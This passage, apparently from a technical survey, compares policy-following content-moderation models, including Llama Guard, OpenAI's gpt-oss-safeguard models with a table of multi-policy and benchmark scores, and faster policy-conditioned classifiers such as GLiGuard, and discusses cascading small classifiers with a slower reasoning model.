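Llama Guard, a model trained to detect a fixed list of harms, was worse at following a new policy than the general-purpose model it came from. It scored 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's whole policy did not close the gap.

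OpenAI trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, specifically to apply whatever policy the user supplies. The most relevant test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a model several policies at once and counts its answer as correct only if it labels the text correctly under every one of them. The other two columns give F1 on a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot:

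| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training a model to follow policies raised its score on the multi-policy test by 14 points, compared with about 2.5 points on the public sets. Scores on the multi-policy test are low partly because a model must be right on every policy for its answer to count. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would be right on all five only 47% of the time. The test's policies and labels are OpenAI's own, so the results may not carry over to another organisation's rules.

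OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Ibrahim and Zaki found something similar on implicit hate, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa did slightly better than Claude Opus 5. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends using a model that reads a policy when a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, when the content is too nuanced for small classifiers, or when quality and explanations matter more than speed. Most people who need domain adaptation have too few examples.

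Speed is the other limit, and developers have tried to improve it. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a custom policy and either gives a verdict immediately or first writes out how the policy applies. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) put the label definitions into the input of an encoder with only 0.3 billion parameters, which checks a text against all of them in one pass. They designed it for messages to and from language models, not social media posts.

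OpenAI's solution is to run small, fast classifiers on everything and send only selected content to the slower Safety Reasoner. Those classifiers still have to work on the platform's text, so they need adapting too. A model with the platform's policy in its prompt could label their training data, much as Llama did for BERT, but using the platform's definition of harm.
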